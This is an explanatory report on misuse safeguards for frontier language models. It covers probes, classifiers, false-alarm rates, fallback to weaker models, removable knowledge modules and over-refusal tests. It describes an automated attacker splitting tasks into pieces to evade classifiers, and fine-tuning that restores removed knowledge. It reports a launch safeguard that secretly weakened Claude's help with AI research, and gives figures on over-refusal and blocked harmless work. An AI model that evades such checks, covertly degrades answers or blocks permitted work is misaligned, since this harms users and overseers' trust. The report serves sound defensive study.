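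Here *a* is the list of numbers from all the layers, and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. A total of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a total of 3 gives about 95%. Since the model has to compute *a* anyway to write its answer, the probe adds almost no computation. For one open-weight model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

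Training the probe is harder because each label covers a whole exchange, while the probe has to classify every token. A harmful exchange can open with the same words as a harmless one, and ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% on that shared opening, even though nothing harmful has happened yet. The researchers averaged the totals over 16 tokens, so that one odd token could not raise an alarm. They also gave the most weight in training to the positions where the probe was most confident of harm. Each position's weight is e raised to the power of its averaged total, divided by the sum of these values over all positions. If three positions have totals of −2, 0 and 3, the last gets about 95% of the weight and the first gets less than 1%. The probe can therefore treat the harmless opening of a harmful exchange as harmless with almost no penalty, but a confident false alarm is penalised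 heavily.

The probe did almost as well as a small separate classifier on about 7,000 recorded attacks, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the two worked better than using either alone or combining two separate classifiers, because the probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes. A probe works only on the model whose activity it was trained to read, so the developer needs a new one for each model.

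| System | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts | Share of real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 19 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, both classifiers | 28 | 9 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 5 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is the most certain of these improvements. The last system's robustness score depends on a single weakness found in about 198,000 attempts, so chance could explain much of its lead over the two systems above it. Cunningham and colleagues compare the last system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design, its refusal rate was only 0.073%, so most of the improvement came before the probe was added. They measured the 0.05%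 by running the last system on a month of live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on its flags.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company handles 10 million sessions and 1 in 10,000, or 1,000 in total, is misuse. Its detector catches 95% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Even with those rates, it produces about 100,000 false alarms and only 950 true ones.

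| False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 950 | about 100,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 950 | about 10,000 | 9% |
| 0.05% | 950 | about 5,000 | 16% |
| 0.01% | 950 | about 1,000 | 49% |

Catching more misuse barely changes the share of alarms that are correct. With a false positive rate of 1%, only 1% of alarms would be correct even if the detector caught all 1,000 harmful sessions. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate has to be about as low as the rate of misuse. A developer that wants to trust its alarms should therefore work mainly on reducing false positives. For the same reason, counting alarms gives a misleading estimate of misuse unless the developer corrects for the detector's errors.

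A second stage helps a great deal if its mistakes differ from those of the first. In this example, the second stage would examine about 101,000 flagged sessions instead of 10 million. If it kept 95% of the true alarms and dismissed 99% of the false ones, about 900 true alarms and 1,000 false ones would remain, and 47% of alarms would be right. But if both stages tended to flag the same innocent requests, the second would dismiss far fewer false alarms. This is a good reason to pair a classifier with a probe instead of another classifier.

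Published false positive rates are also hard to compare because some count requests and others count sessions. At a rate of 0.05% per request, a session of 200 requests has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.9995²⁰⁰), if the errors are independent. People who use a model as an agent for hours of programming will therefore trigger its classifiers far more often than people who ask it a quick question.

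### What can follow an alarm

Refusal is the simplest response to a detection. It denies an attacker an answer, but with a false positive rate of 1%, it would also leave about 100,000 legitimate sessions in the example without one.

With fallback, a less capable model answers the request instead. Anthropic argues that an answer from Claude Opus 4.8, the fallback for Fable 5 at its launch, is far better for the user than a refusal from Fable 5. Attackers gain no more than they could have got by using the weaker model directly. In one test of exploit-writing without evasion, Fable 5's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gave no uplift over Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks.

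Honest users still lose some performance when a weaker model takes over. On Terminal-Bench, a test of programming through a command line, Fable 5's safeguards interrupted 20.9% of attempts, and Opus 4.8 finished them. With this fallback, Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88% without the safeguards and 82.7% for Opus 4.8 alone, so the safeguards removed most of Fable 5's advantage on this test. Software companies that use Fable 5 through Anthropic's programming interface get a block with a reason attached by default, and have to set up the fallback themselves.

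Falling back to a weaker model protects less as that model improves. Anthropic falls back to its most recent Opus model, which by August was Opus 5. Opus 5 is almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding software flaws, so the fallback does little to hinder an attacker looking for them unless Opus 5's own classifiers intervene. Opus 5 is further behind Mythos 5 at writing exploits, and Anthropic considers it clearly weaker than Fable 5 in biology.

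A company can also use silent degradation, letting the strong model answer but secretly making the answer worse. This may waste attackers' time, whereas a visible block shows them which requests to reword. But mkotlikov, in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, points out that users can see a mistaken refusal and go elsewhere, but can't detect a mistaken degradation. This objection is much stronger because misuse is rare, so nearly everyone affected would be innocent. For example, a defender who unknowingly installs a bad patch is worse off than one whose request the model refused.

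The company can instead let the answer through and review the account later. This doesn't interrupt anyone, and a reviewer can look at many requests before deciding whether to warn or ban the user. But checking 100,000 false alarms at five minutes each would take more than 8,000 hours. Review also comes too late if one answer is enough to cause the harm, so it suits misuse that builds up over time, such as a series of break-ins, better than it suits a request for the missing step in making a pathogen.

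These drawbacks are a reason to match the severity of the response to the strength of the evidence. A visible fallback is tolerable even when most alarms are false, but a developer should ban an account only after someone has reviewed it. For the few subjects where a single answer could be catastrophic, a developer can justify refusing outright on weak evidence.

### How Fable 5's safeguards changed

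Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with visible fallback in three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). A probe screened all traffic for cyber misuse and passed suspicious exchanges to a classifier. To train the classifier, Anthropic collected harmful exchanges, added imitations of the attacks that worried it most, and gave extra weight to long agentic tasks because they make large-scale abuse possible.

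Anthropic chose a wider safety margin than for any earlier model. Waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, acknowledged in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* that some legitimate scientific and security work would also go to Opus 4.8. Fewer than 5% of sessions fell back to that model. If the figure was close to 5% and misuse was as rare as in the example above, at most 1 flagged session in 500 was misuse. Classifiers working as intended could produce that result, because Anthropic had set them to block far more than misuse.

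The launch version also had a safeguard that limited Claude's effectiveness on requests aimed at developing frontier language models, such as designing large-scale training systems. Anthropic was worried about speeding up other developers who might not have comparable safeguards. It wrote in the first version of the system card that these limits would "not be visible to the user", but didn't mention them in the main announcement.

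The Context's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that the safeguard's methods included changing the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity and light fine-tuning. The current system card confirms only that the safeguard modified the model's capabilities as it ran. It also reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures.

Researchers objected within a day. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that the company with the best model should stop using it for its own frontier research and let everyone else use it for theirs. mkotlikov doubted that a classifier could apply the restriction accurately, because code for training a small model looks much like code for training a frontier one. On 10 June Anthropic announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as in the other areas. It apologised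 for making "the wrong tradeoff", in a statement quoted by Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of restriction altogether.

The export controls that followed the Amazon researchers' bypass took effect on 12 June and barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which in effect widened the safety margin again.

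The August update instead cut biology fallbacks by 85%. This mostly helped people asking about symptoms, laboratory results or coursework. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered fallback, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

With Fable 5.1, in September, Anthropic chose a wider cyber safety margin because the model was more capable, yet reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Both are possible if the classifier has become better at telling harmful requests from legitimate ones. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session for some users, but ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* quotes the company as attributing this partly to new rules that let the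 model look for vulnerabilities. The figure therefore combines better detection with a narrower definition of what to block. Axios also reports an 85% cut in medical and biological interventions, which probably reflects the same improvement reported in August, since Fable 5.1 has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

The excess blocking had a commercial cost. The entrepreneur Joseph Perla told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. If cautious safeguards lead people to switch to a model with weaker ones, those safeguards prevent less misuse than the number of blocked requests suggests.

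### Harmful tasks in harmless pieces

Someone planning a harmful task can ask for its parts separately. A person attacking a company might first ask what software a server runs, then ask for an explanation of a published flaw in that software, and later ask for help with a script that doesn't work. Administrators ask for these things every day, so a detector that scores each request separately will correctly give each a low score. Lowering the threshold enough to catch the attacker would block the administrators too.

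A detector that reads the whole conversation has more evidence to use. The testing company 10a Labs found that Fable 5's classifiers reacted to the broader pattern of an operation once enough of its pieces had appeared. Anthropic built an automated attacker that could break a task into smaller parts and start again whenever the safeguards blocked it. The attacker completed 73% of a set of short cyber tasks with Opus 4.7 and 57% with Opus 4.8, but only 5% with Fable 5.

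The model itself can also detect misuse spread across several requests. In one test, a simulated user asked for the components of a covert influence campaign one at a time, as separate technical questions. Mythos 5 declined the later requests because of what the user had already assembled through the earlier ones.

Detection within a conversation still takes time. In the exploit-writing test mentioned above, the classifiers flagged the conversation after an average of 27 turns, when the model had already done some work. A user can also spread the work over several conversations so that none contains the whole pattern. To catch this, the company has to compare what an account does over days or weeks.

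Several weak signals from one account can together be strong evidence of misuse. Suppose 1 account in 10,000 is misusing the model, and certain kinds of request are each three times as common among those accounts as among the rest. One such request raises the odds of misuse to about 3 in 10,000, which is far too low to act on. If an account makes ten different requests of this kind, and each counts as independent evidence, the odds triple ten times to about 6 to 1, a probability of about 86%. The true probability would be lower because the evidence is not independent, since a penetration tester's job also involves many of these requests together. A reviewer would still need to find out who the user is.

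Account-level detection only works if the company keeps records. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. Its reasons included detecting attacks that span many requests and finding and reducing false positives. It promised not to train new models on the data, to log every time a person looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

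These promises reduce the loss of privacy but don't eliminate it. To find one attacker, the company has to store the conversations of thousands of people who have done nothing wrong, and some of those conversations will contain trade secrets, medical questions or unpatched flaws. Stored data can also leak or become subject to legal demands. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, an analysis for business customers, warns that governments might now be able to see what safety monitoring collects.

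In September Anthropic announced an alternative called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. TechSpot reports that it will let customers keep the monitoring data on their own infrastructure while Anthropic's misuse-detection systems continue to run. This should suit a bank or hospital that must keep control of its records. It is less reassuring when the customer is misusing the model, unless Anthropic can prevent the customer from altering or withholding the records.

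No company can see the whole pattern if a user divides the work among several accounts or several companies' models. Linking accounts would require more personal information, such as payment details or proof of identity, and linking activity across companies would require them to share data about their users. Each step would catch some attackers who now escape, but would further reduce everyone else's privacy.

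## Building the model so that a capability can be switched off

Refusal training and classifiers leave a dangerous skill in the model, while data filtering removes it for everyone, including approved users. A developer could instead serve approved users and the public from one model by putting the skill in a removable module. During training, the developer steers what the model learns about the dangerous subject into a designated set of weights. These weights stay on for approved users and are switched off for everyone else. Someone who got past the public version's refusals and classifiers would reach a model that knew little about the subject.

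So far, models have been built this way only in research, and those models are smaller than the leading ones. Companies that offer different versions to different users do so by checking who the users are and relaxing the safeguards for some of them.

### Steering what a model learns

During training, the model predicts a passage, and a program calculates how much a small change in each weight would change the prediction error. The program uses this number, called the weight's gradient, to adjust the weight in the direction that reduces the error. Normally every batch of text changes every weight slightly, so knowledge of viruses ends up in the same weights as knowledge of cooking.

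*Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to control which weights store the knowledge. The developer multiplies the gradients by a mask, a set of numbers that depends on what the text is about. Most masks contain only ones, which let an update through, and zeros, which block it. Suppose a model has two weights, one general and one reserved for virology. If a virology paper produces gradients of 0.4 and 0.3, a mask of 0 and 1 turns them into 0 and 0.3, so only the reserved weight changes. The model still uses both weights to predict the text, because the mask affects only the learning. After training, the developer can set the reserved weight to zero.

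The main advantage of this method over filtering is how it handles dangerous text that nobody has labelled. Once the reserved weights have encoded some virology from labelled papers, the model relies largely on them to predict an unlabelled virology paper, so they should also receive most of the update. Researchers call this absorption. With filtering, the model learns from a missed document as it does from any other.

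### Selective gradient masking

In December 2025, *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues) proposed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. The original method masked the signals that travel back through the network during training, which distorted the gradients of other weights and still let dangerous text change some of the general ones. The newer method calculates every gradient as usual, then sets those of the general weights to zero just before the update.

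| Text | While the model predicts it | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as dangerous | All weights are active | Only the reserved weights |
| Labelled as harmless | The reserved weights are set to zero | Only the general weights |
| Unlabelled or uncertain | All weights are active | All weights |

The rule for harmless text trains the model to work without the reserved weights, so deleting them later does little damage. Only some of the harmless text needs this treatment. In one experiment, the researchers applied the rule to a tenth of it and left the rest unlabelled.

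To test how well the method works with mislabelled data, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, and treated Spanish as the dangerous subject. They withheld the label from a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, so less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the general weights. A filter that missed the same stories would have left all 144 million tokens in the training data. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

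The measurements partly support the absorption explanation. Unlabelled Spanish text changed the reserved weights much more than English text. But it changed the general weights almost as much as English text, which is hard to reconcile with so little leakage. The researchers suspect that the direction of the changes matters as well as their size.

Spanish is probably easier to isolate than a branch of science, because it has so many words of its own. The researchers therefore also tried to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia. An automatic classifier had labelled each article by topic, so some biology remained in articles labelled as medicine or chemistry. They compared selective masking with a weak filter that dropped only the biology articles and a strict one that also dropped medicine, chemistry and the environment. Selective masking removed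 more biology than either filter and preserved more of the neighbouring subjects than the strict one. But the model needed about 5% more computing power to reach the same level on general subjects.

The removal was also hard to undo. To restore the model's performance in biology to that of an unfiltered model, the researchers had to retrain it on 92 million tokens of biology, the same amount a strictly filtered model needed. A model treated with RMU, the unlearning method described earlier, needed only 13 million. The original training data contained roughly 137 million tokens of biology, so an attacker would have to teach the model much of the subject again.

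These models are too small to have dangerous skills, and Shilov and colleagues describe the results as a proof of concept. Biology also made up nearly 4% of the training text, probably more than a dangerous subject would in practice.

### GRAM: several switches in one model

A developer may want to restrict several subjects and give different users access to different combinations of them. A virology laboratory, for example, doesn't need nuclear physics. In July 2026, Roland and colleagues, mostly from the company AE Studio and two from Anthropic, published a method for this called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules).

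Each layer of an ordinary language model contains a large block of weights known as an MLP. GRAM keeps this block as the core and adds a smaller block, or module, for each restricted subject. In the main experiment each module was a tenth of the size of the core. The layer adds up the outputs of whichever blocks are on:

output = core(x) + m₁ · module₁(x) + m₂ · module₂(x) + …

Here *x* is the layer's input, and each *m* is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. The developer sets these values when serving the model, so switching a module on or off takes no retraining.

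Two probabilities control which weights each kind of text updates during training. On virology text, the core and the virology module are both active. The module always learns, but the core learns only with a set probability, which was 50% in the main experiment. A higher probability makes the model better at virology, but the model also keeps more virology knowledge when the module is off. On general text, the core always learns, and 20% of the time a randomly chosen module is switched on and learns too. This trains the core to work with or without modules, but too high a probability makes the whole model worse.

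In the main experiment of Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, training updated the general weights on about half of the dual-use text. The paper's description of those weights as temporarily frozen during training on such text is therefore a simplification.

Roland and colleagues report their results as compute ratios. They train an ordinary model on all the data and record how its prediction error falls. For any other model, they find the point in the ordinary model's training at which it had the same error, and divide by the full length of that training:

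compute ratio = steps the ordinary model needed to reach this error ÷ its total steps

Suppose the ordinary model trains for 100,000 steps, and its error on virology text is 2.1 after 60,000 steps and 2.0 at the end. If a GRAM model with its virology module off has an error of 2.1, its compute ratio is 0.6. An ideal system would have a ratio of at least 1 on everything the developer wants to keep and 0 on everything else. But virology papers are mostly written in ordinary English, so even a model that was never trained on one can predict much of the text. A ratio of 0.6 therefore doesn't mean the model has kept 60% of its virology knowledge.

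The researchers first tried GRAM on children's stories, with four story topics as the removable subjects. When a topic's module was on, the ratio for that topic averaged 0.95, compared with 0.96 for models trained on filtered data. When they switched off the module for stories about deadlines, the ratio for that topic fell to 0.61, slightly below the 0.65 achieved with filtering.

They then trained a model with 800 million weights on web text, code and scientific papers. It had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. They wanted five versions of the model, one with every module off and four with a single module on. Filtering required a training run for each version, while GRAM produced roughly equal results with one run and a fifth of the computing power.

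The amount of training saved depends on how many versions a developer wants. Four modules can be switched on or off in 16 combinations, and filtering would need a separate training run for each. GRAM's performance held up when several modules were on together. A developer that wanted only a public version and a trusted one would save at most half the training.

A simpler method did about as well as GRAM in much of this comparison. The researchers trained a model on filtered text, froze it, and then trained a small add-on (a LoRA adapter) for each restricted subject. With complete labels, the adapters matched GRAM with the same training compute. They did worse when several were on at once, and much worse when half the training data had no labels. In that test, the ratio on switched-off subjects was 0.85 for both adapters and filtering, but 0.60 for GRAM. A developer with reliable labels and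 only one restricted subject may have little reason to choose GRAM. But reliable labels are hard to get for hundreds of millions of documents, so the test with missing labels is the stronger argument for GRAM.

GRAM also performed about as well as filtering at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and the gap between subjects left on and subjects switched off widened as the models grew. The evidence is weakest for the two largest sizes, which the researchers trained only once each. At 5 billion weights, GRAM scored suspiciously high on the subject it kept, which the researchers attribute to their training settings. They plot their guess at the correct value beside that score.

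The test of whether an attacker could restore a missing subject was fairly mild. Roland and colleagues retrained each model on about half a million tokens from the subject. For the 800-million-weight model, that was about an eightieth of the tokens per subject in its training data. O'Brien and colleagues retrained their filtered models on about 600 times as many tokens. Roland and colleagues also used the same number of tokens for every model size, even though the larger models had more training data, which made the attack relatively weaker on them. Anthropic reports that bypassing the protection became relatively harder with scale, but the fixed number of tokens would have produced some of that effect by itself.

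All of these models had only been pretrained. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning would change their weights again, and Roland and colleagues don't know whether that would make the modules more or less separate.

### REX: adding removable parts to a finished model

Gradient masking and GRAM have to start at the beginning of pretraining, so they can't be used on a model that already exists. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, October 2026) presents REX, a method for moving dangerous knowledge out of a finished model's ordinary weights and into new ones. REX works on mixture-of-experts models, a common design in which each layer contains many small networks called experts. For every token, a component called the router scores the experts and uses only the highest-scoring few. The version of Qwen3.5 in the study has 35 billion weights and 40 layers, each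 with 256 experts, and the router picks eight experts per layer for each token.

REX adds eight new experts to every layer. To choose their starting weights, the researchers count how often the router picks each existing expert on dangerous text and subtract how often it picks the same expert on general text. They then copy the eight experts with the largest difference. Copying the experts picked most often on dangerous text would mostly produce general-purpose ones that are picked often on all text. The researchers also scale down the original experts so that they compete less with the copies. Setting the originals to zero would have badly damaged the model's general abilities.

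Further training then separates the two kinds of knowledge. Training on dangerous text updates only the new experts, and training on general text updates only the original ones. On general text, the new experts' scores are set to minus infinity so that the router can't select them and the model is trained to work without them. The original experts are no longer trained on dangerous text, so their knowledge of it fades. The router is trained on both kinds of text, while the parts of the model that every token passes through stay frozen.

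Two penalties train the router where to send each token. One applies when the new experts do too little of the work on dangerous text or too much on general text. The other applies on general text when a new expert comes close to being selected. Suppose the eighth-highest score among the original experts is 2.0, the best new expert scores 1.9, and the required margin is 0.5. The new expert is only 0.1 below the cut-off, which is 0.4 short of the margin, so the penalty is 0.4. After this training on biology, the new experts did 65–76% of the work on dangerous text, up from 17–27%.

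Finally, the researchers remove the new experts and apply a light round of RMU to the rest of the model. They can put the experts back to produce the full version.

Removing the new experts from the full version of Qwen3.5 lowered its score on the biology questions in WMDP, Li and colleagues' benchmark, by 48.4 points, from 80.8% to 32.4%. It lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 2.9 points. The public version scored 5.2 points below the original Qwen3.5 on MMLU because the rest of the process also lowered the score.

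Some of the knowledge is also stored outside the new experts. Before the round of RMU, the model still scored 62.9% with those experts removed. The 48.4-point difference is between two versions whose shared weights had both been through RMU. The new experts therefore contain enough biology knowledge to restore almost all of the original score, but much of the removal depended on unlearning, which is usually easy to reverse.

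Jin and colleagues therefore tested how well the removal lasted. They fine-tuned each version on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions and answers, after filtering out material about the life sciences.

| Qwen3.5 on WMDP biology questions | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| REX, full version | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| REX, fine-tuned whole, then experts removed | 32.4% | 42.8% |
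| REX, experts removed, then fine-tuned | 32.4% | 63.0% |
| RMU alone, the best of nine unlearning methods at the start | 44.1% | 78.3% |

A developer can expect the score of 42.8% if it does all its own fine-tuning with the new experts attached and removes them just before release. During that fine-tuning, the router sends text related to the dangerous subject to the new experts, so whatever they relearn is removed with them. But people who download the public version don't have those experts. If they fine-tune it, 63% is the better guide, and the model recovered to that score without any biology in the training material. Someone trying to restore the knowledge would use text about exactly that subject. For an open-weight release, REX looks clearly better than unlearning alone, but this evidence doesn't show that it would stop a determined attacker.

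The results on cybersecurity questions looked more durable. Qwen3.5's score fell from 57.6% to 28.2%, and was 27.3% after fine-tuning with the experts attached. Even when the researchers fine-tuned it without the experts, it reached only 35.9%.

Legitimate users lost some neighbouring knowledge as well. Biology and health questions make up 15% of MMLU but accounted for most of the fall in its score when REX removed dangerous biology. The public version of another model, Intern-S2, got 68.2% of those questions right, compared with 85.8% for a version that had been through RMU alone. A medical student using the public version would notice that difference, although the overall score does not show it.

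### What the tests and the switches leave out

WMDP has become the usual test for this kind of work because it is quick to run and safe to publish. But it is multiple-choice, and always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, so it is hard to tell how much biology a model that scores 42.8% still knows. A high score is also limited evidence that a model could help an attacker. Recognising the right answer among four is much easier than working out why a laboratory procedure failed, and a model can know the names of many kinds of attack without being able to write a working exploit. A fall in the score therefore shows that a method has suppressed some knowledge, but not how much less the model could help an attacker. The compute ratio has a similar weakness, since it measures how well a model predicts text about a subject, not what it can do.

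For exploit-writing, a larger difficulty is that these switches turn off whole subjects. GRAM's cybersecurity module learned from research papers on security in general, so switching it off would remove help with finding and patching flaws as well as exploiting them. A developer could try to route only exploits into a module, but much of the skill of writing an exploit comes from understanding programs, which the core has to learn anyway. Roland and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to cleanly separate a restricted capability from a wanted one when the two overlap heavily. Switches, like filtering, are better suited to specialised biology.

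Switching off a module, like filtering data, can't stop users from supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to have this weakness and recommend it as one of several layers of protection, so a hosted model would still need a classifier.

No company appears to have put a removable module into a commercial model. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its production models and is "not sure it ever will". Roland and colleagues acknowledge that the method would take a lot of engineering and add complexity that developers may prefer to avoid. Nobody has tried it above 5 billion weights, so companies have good reason to be wary of using it in an expensive training run.

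### Who gets the full version

Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which differ only in their safeguards, show how a company can offer two levels of capability without modules. Using different safeguards is much easier than building a module, but anyone who gets past Fable 5's classifiers can use every skill that Mythos 5 has.

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 with about 50 organisations it had selected, including Microsoft and Nvidia, and gave them an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to test their defences. In June it added 150 more, including power, water, healthcare and communications businesses, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic wanted to give defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers had models as good.

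In August Anthropic added a form of access in which users never talk to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that direct access carries the greatest risk, because a malicious user can try to steer the model. A product that runs Mythos 5 in the background and returns only a patch or a security alert gives that user much less opportunity to do so. Anthropic's scanner, Claude Security, works this way. It searches a customer's code and reports each flaw with a severity rating and a suggested fix, and a person has to approve every patch.

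This compromise is appealing for finding flaws because most customers want the fix and have no use for an exploit. It is less useful to penetration testers, who need to direct the model themselves. It also carries some risk because, although Anthropic intends the scanner for code that the customer owns, anyone can copy an open-source project, and a list of its unpatched flaws would help an attacker.

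For people who do need direct access, Anthropic introduced three tiers in October, each with its own safeguards and checks.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Main evidence | Identity and a description of the security work | Proof of established offensive testing, such as accreditation | Authority to test critical systems, and tasks that Red Team Access blocks |
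| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

The most basic demand on users is proof of identity. Individuals need a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie, and organisations provide their registration number and address. For Red Team Access, an organisation must also attest that it runs background checks and controls the devices its staff use. Every tier requires multi-factor authentication and access keys that last no more than a week. These rules make sense because a stolen account would give a thief the same access as the person Anthropic had checked, but they are a burden for small organisations without a security department.

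Enrolled users usually have to let Anthropic keep their data so that it can look for misuse. Identity checks make this monitoring more necessary, because a penetration tester with a real employer and a clean record can still attack a system without permission. Once the classifiers are relaxed, monitoring is one of the few ways to find out. Organisations that already have an exemption from data retention can keep it for internal work. Most customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock can't join because, according to an earlier version of Anthropic's rules, Bedrock doesn't yet let people review what the automatic systems flag.

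Two days is quick for a planned project, but a company that discovers a break-in needs help the same day. A company in the position Hugging Face was in during July would have to apply for Defense Access in advance, and many won't think of that until they are under attack.

The rules exclude some honest people. An independent researcher can get Defense Access but not Red Team Access, even if they develop exploits for a living. A small testing firm without a recognised credential needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Approval normally covers only an organisation's own systems, and a firm needs separate permission to use the model for clients. Anthropic may also refuse an organisation because of where it operates, if a government could force it to hand over its access, or because it mainly serves military, intelligence or police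 customers. Anthropic's reason is that these customers might pass the capability on or use it for something else. A hospital's security team could therefore be refused because of the country it operates in, regardless of its own conduct.

Biologists have had to wait longer. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it planned to give selected researchers a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones. Anthropic was cautious partly because of a test with adeno-associated viruses, which carry gene therapies into cells. Mythos-class models were better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the virus's shell, though Anthropic hadn't trained them for the task. The same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

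By late August, Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in a life-sciences programme it was setting up with the US government. Other professional biologists and chemists were still limited to its Opus models. The same announcement offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, but these didn't let biologists and chemists outside the programme use the strongest model for work in their own field. A slower start is easier to defend here than in computer security because a single mistake with a pathogen could be catastrophic. But the delay also holds back work on vaccines and treatments, and the discoveries missed as a result are hard to count.

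OpenAI has a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which it expanded on in an April post (listed in AppSec Santa, 2026). Its specialised models, GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber, are also for vetted defenders. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that this gives AI companies a new kind of power, because they help decide which defenders can use the best tools. A security firm that fails the check may lose business to a rival that passes.

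Removable modules wouldn't change this, because someone would still have to decide whose modules to switch on. For the most dangerous skills, an imperfect check seems better than giving the capability to everyone, including attackers, or withholding it from defenders as well. Anthropic at least publishes its criteria and target times, so applicants know what to prepare. A rejected applicant can apply again after seven days, though the same company will make the decision.

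## Testing the measure before release

Before release, the developer needs to check that legitimate users can still do their work, that the safeguard works when people try to get past it, and that the model hasn't started behaving worse on other subjects. These tests should cover the complete system, with its classifiers and fallback switched on. Testing the model by itself is easier but can give badly misleading results.

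### Harmless requests that look harmful

The usual test of over-refusal is a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a shopkeeper asking about common shoplifting methods in order to watch for them. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) describes two well-known sets. XSTest, from 2024, has 250 safe prompts that share words with unsafe ones. OR-Bench expanded the idea to 80,000 prompts. The OR-Bench paper reports that, across 32 models, those with higher safety scores also tended to refuse more harmless requests. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly.

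If the test contains only harmless requests, a model that never refuses gets a perfect score. The developer should therefore pair each harmless request with a harmful one that differs only in the detail that matters, such as patching a flaw and exploiting the same flaw. The model passes a pair if it helps with the harmless request and declines the harmful one. A model that reacts only to vocabulary will treat both requests alike and fail every pair, even though half of its answers are right.

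Leading models now refuse very few obviously harmless requests. Anthropic tests its models with harmful and harmless prompts in seven languages, covering 16 areas of its usage policy. The harmless prompts concern sensitive subjects but are appropriate to answer.

| Model | Harmless requests refused, model alone | Harmless requests refused, Claude.ai | Harmful requests answered safely, model alone |
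|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 0.35% | 0.55% | 97.46% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 96.65% |
| Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 96.34% |
| Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.49% | 96.94% |

Anthropic adds standing instructions, some about safety, to every conversation on the Claude.ai website. With these instructions, Opus 5 answered 98.54% of harmful requests safely, but it also refused about five times as many harmless requests as it did without them. There is still a trade-off between preventing misuse and allowing legitimate use, though few users would notice it.

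These figures exclude the classifiers, which now do most of the blocking. The same document reports results on FrontierBench, a set of 74 hard tasks that a model carries out through a command line. Many involve science and engineering, such as computational biology or physics simulation. The model makes many calls, or separate requests, during each task. Opus 5's classifiers blocked 5% of calls, in 4% of attempts, while Fable 5's flagged 42% of calls, in 26% of attempts. So a model that on its own refuses only 1 harmless prompt in 10,000 can still be interrupted often once its classifiers are on.

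The interruptions also occurred mostly in long attempts. If 26% of attempts contained at least 42% of the calls, those attempts must have averaged at least 1.6 times as many calls as attempts overall. Either longer attempts give a classifier more chances to react, or an interruption leads to extra calls.

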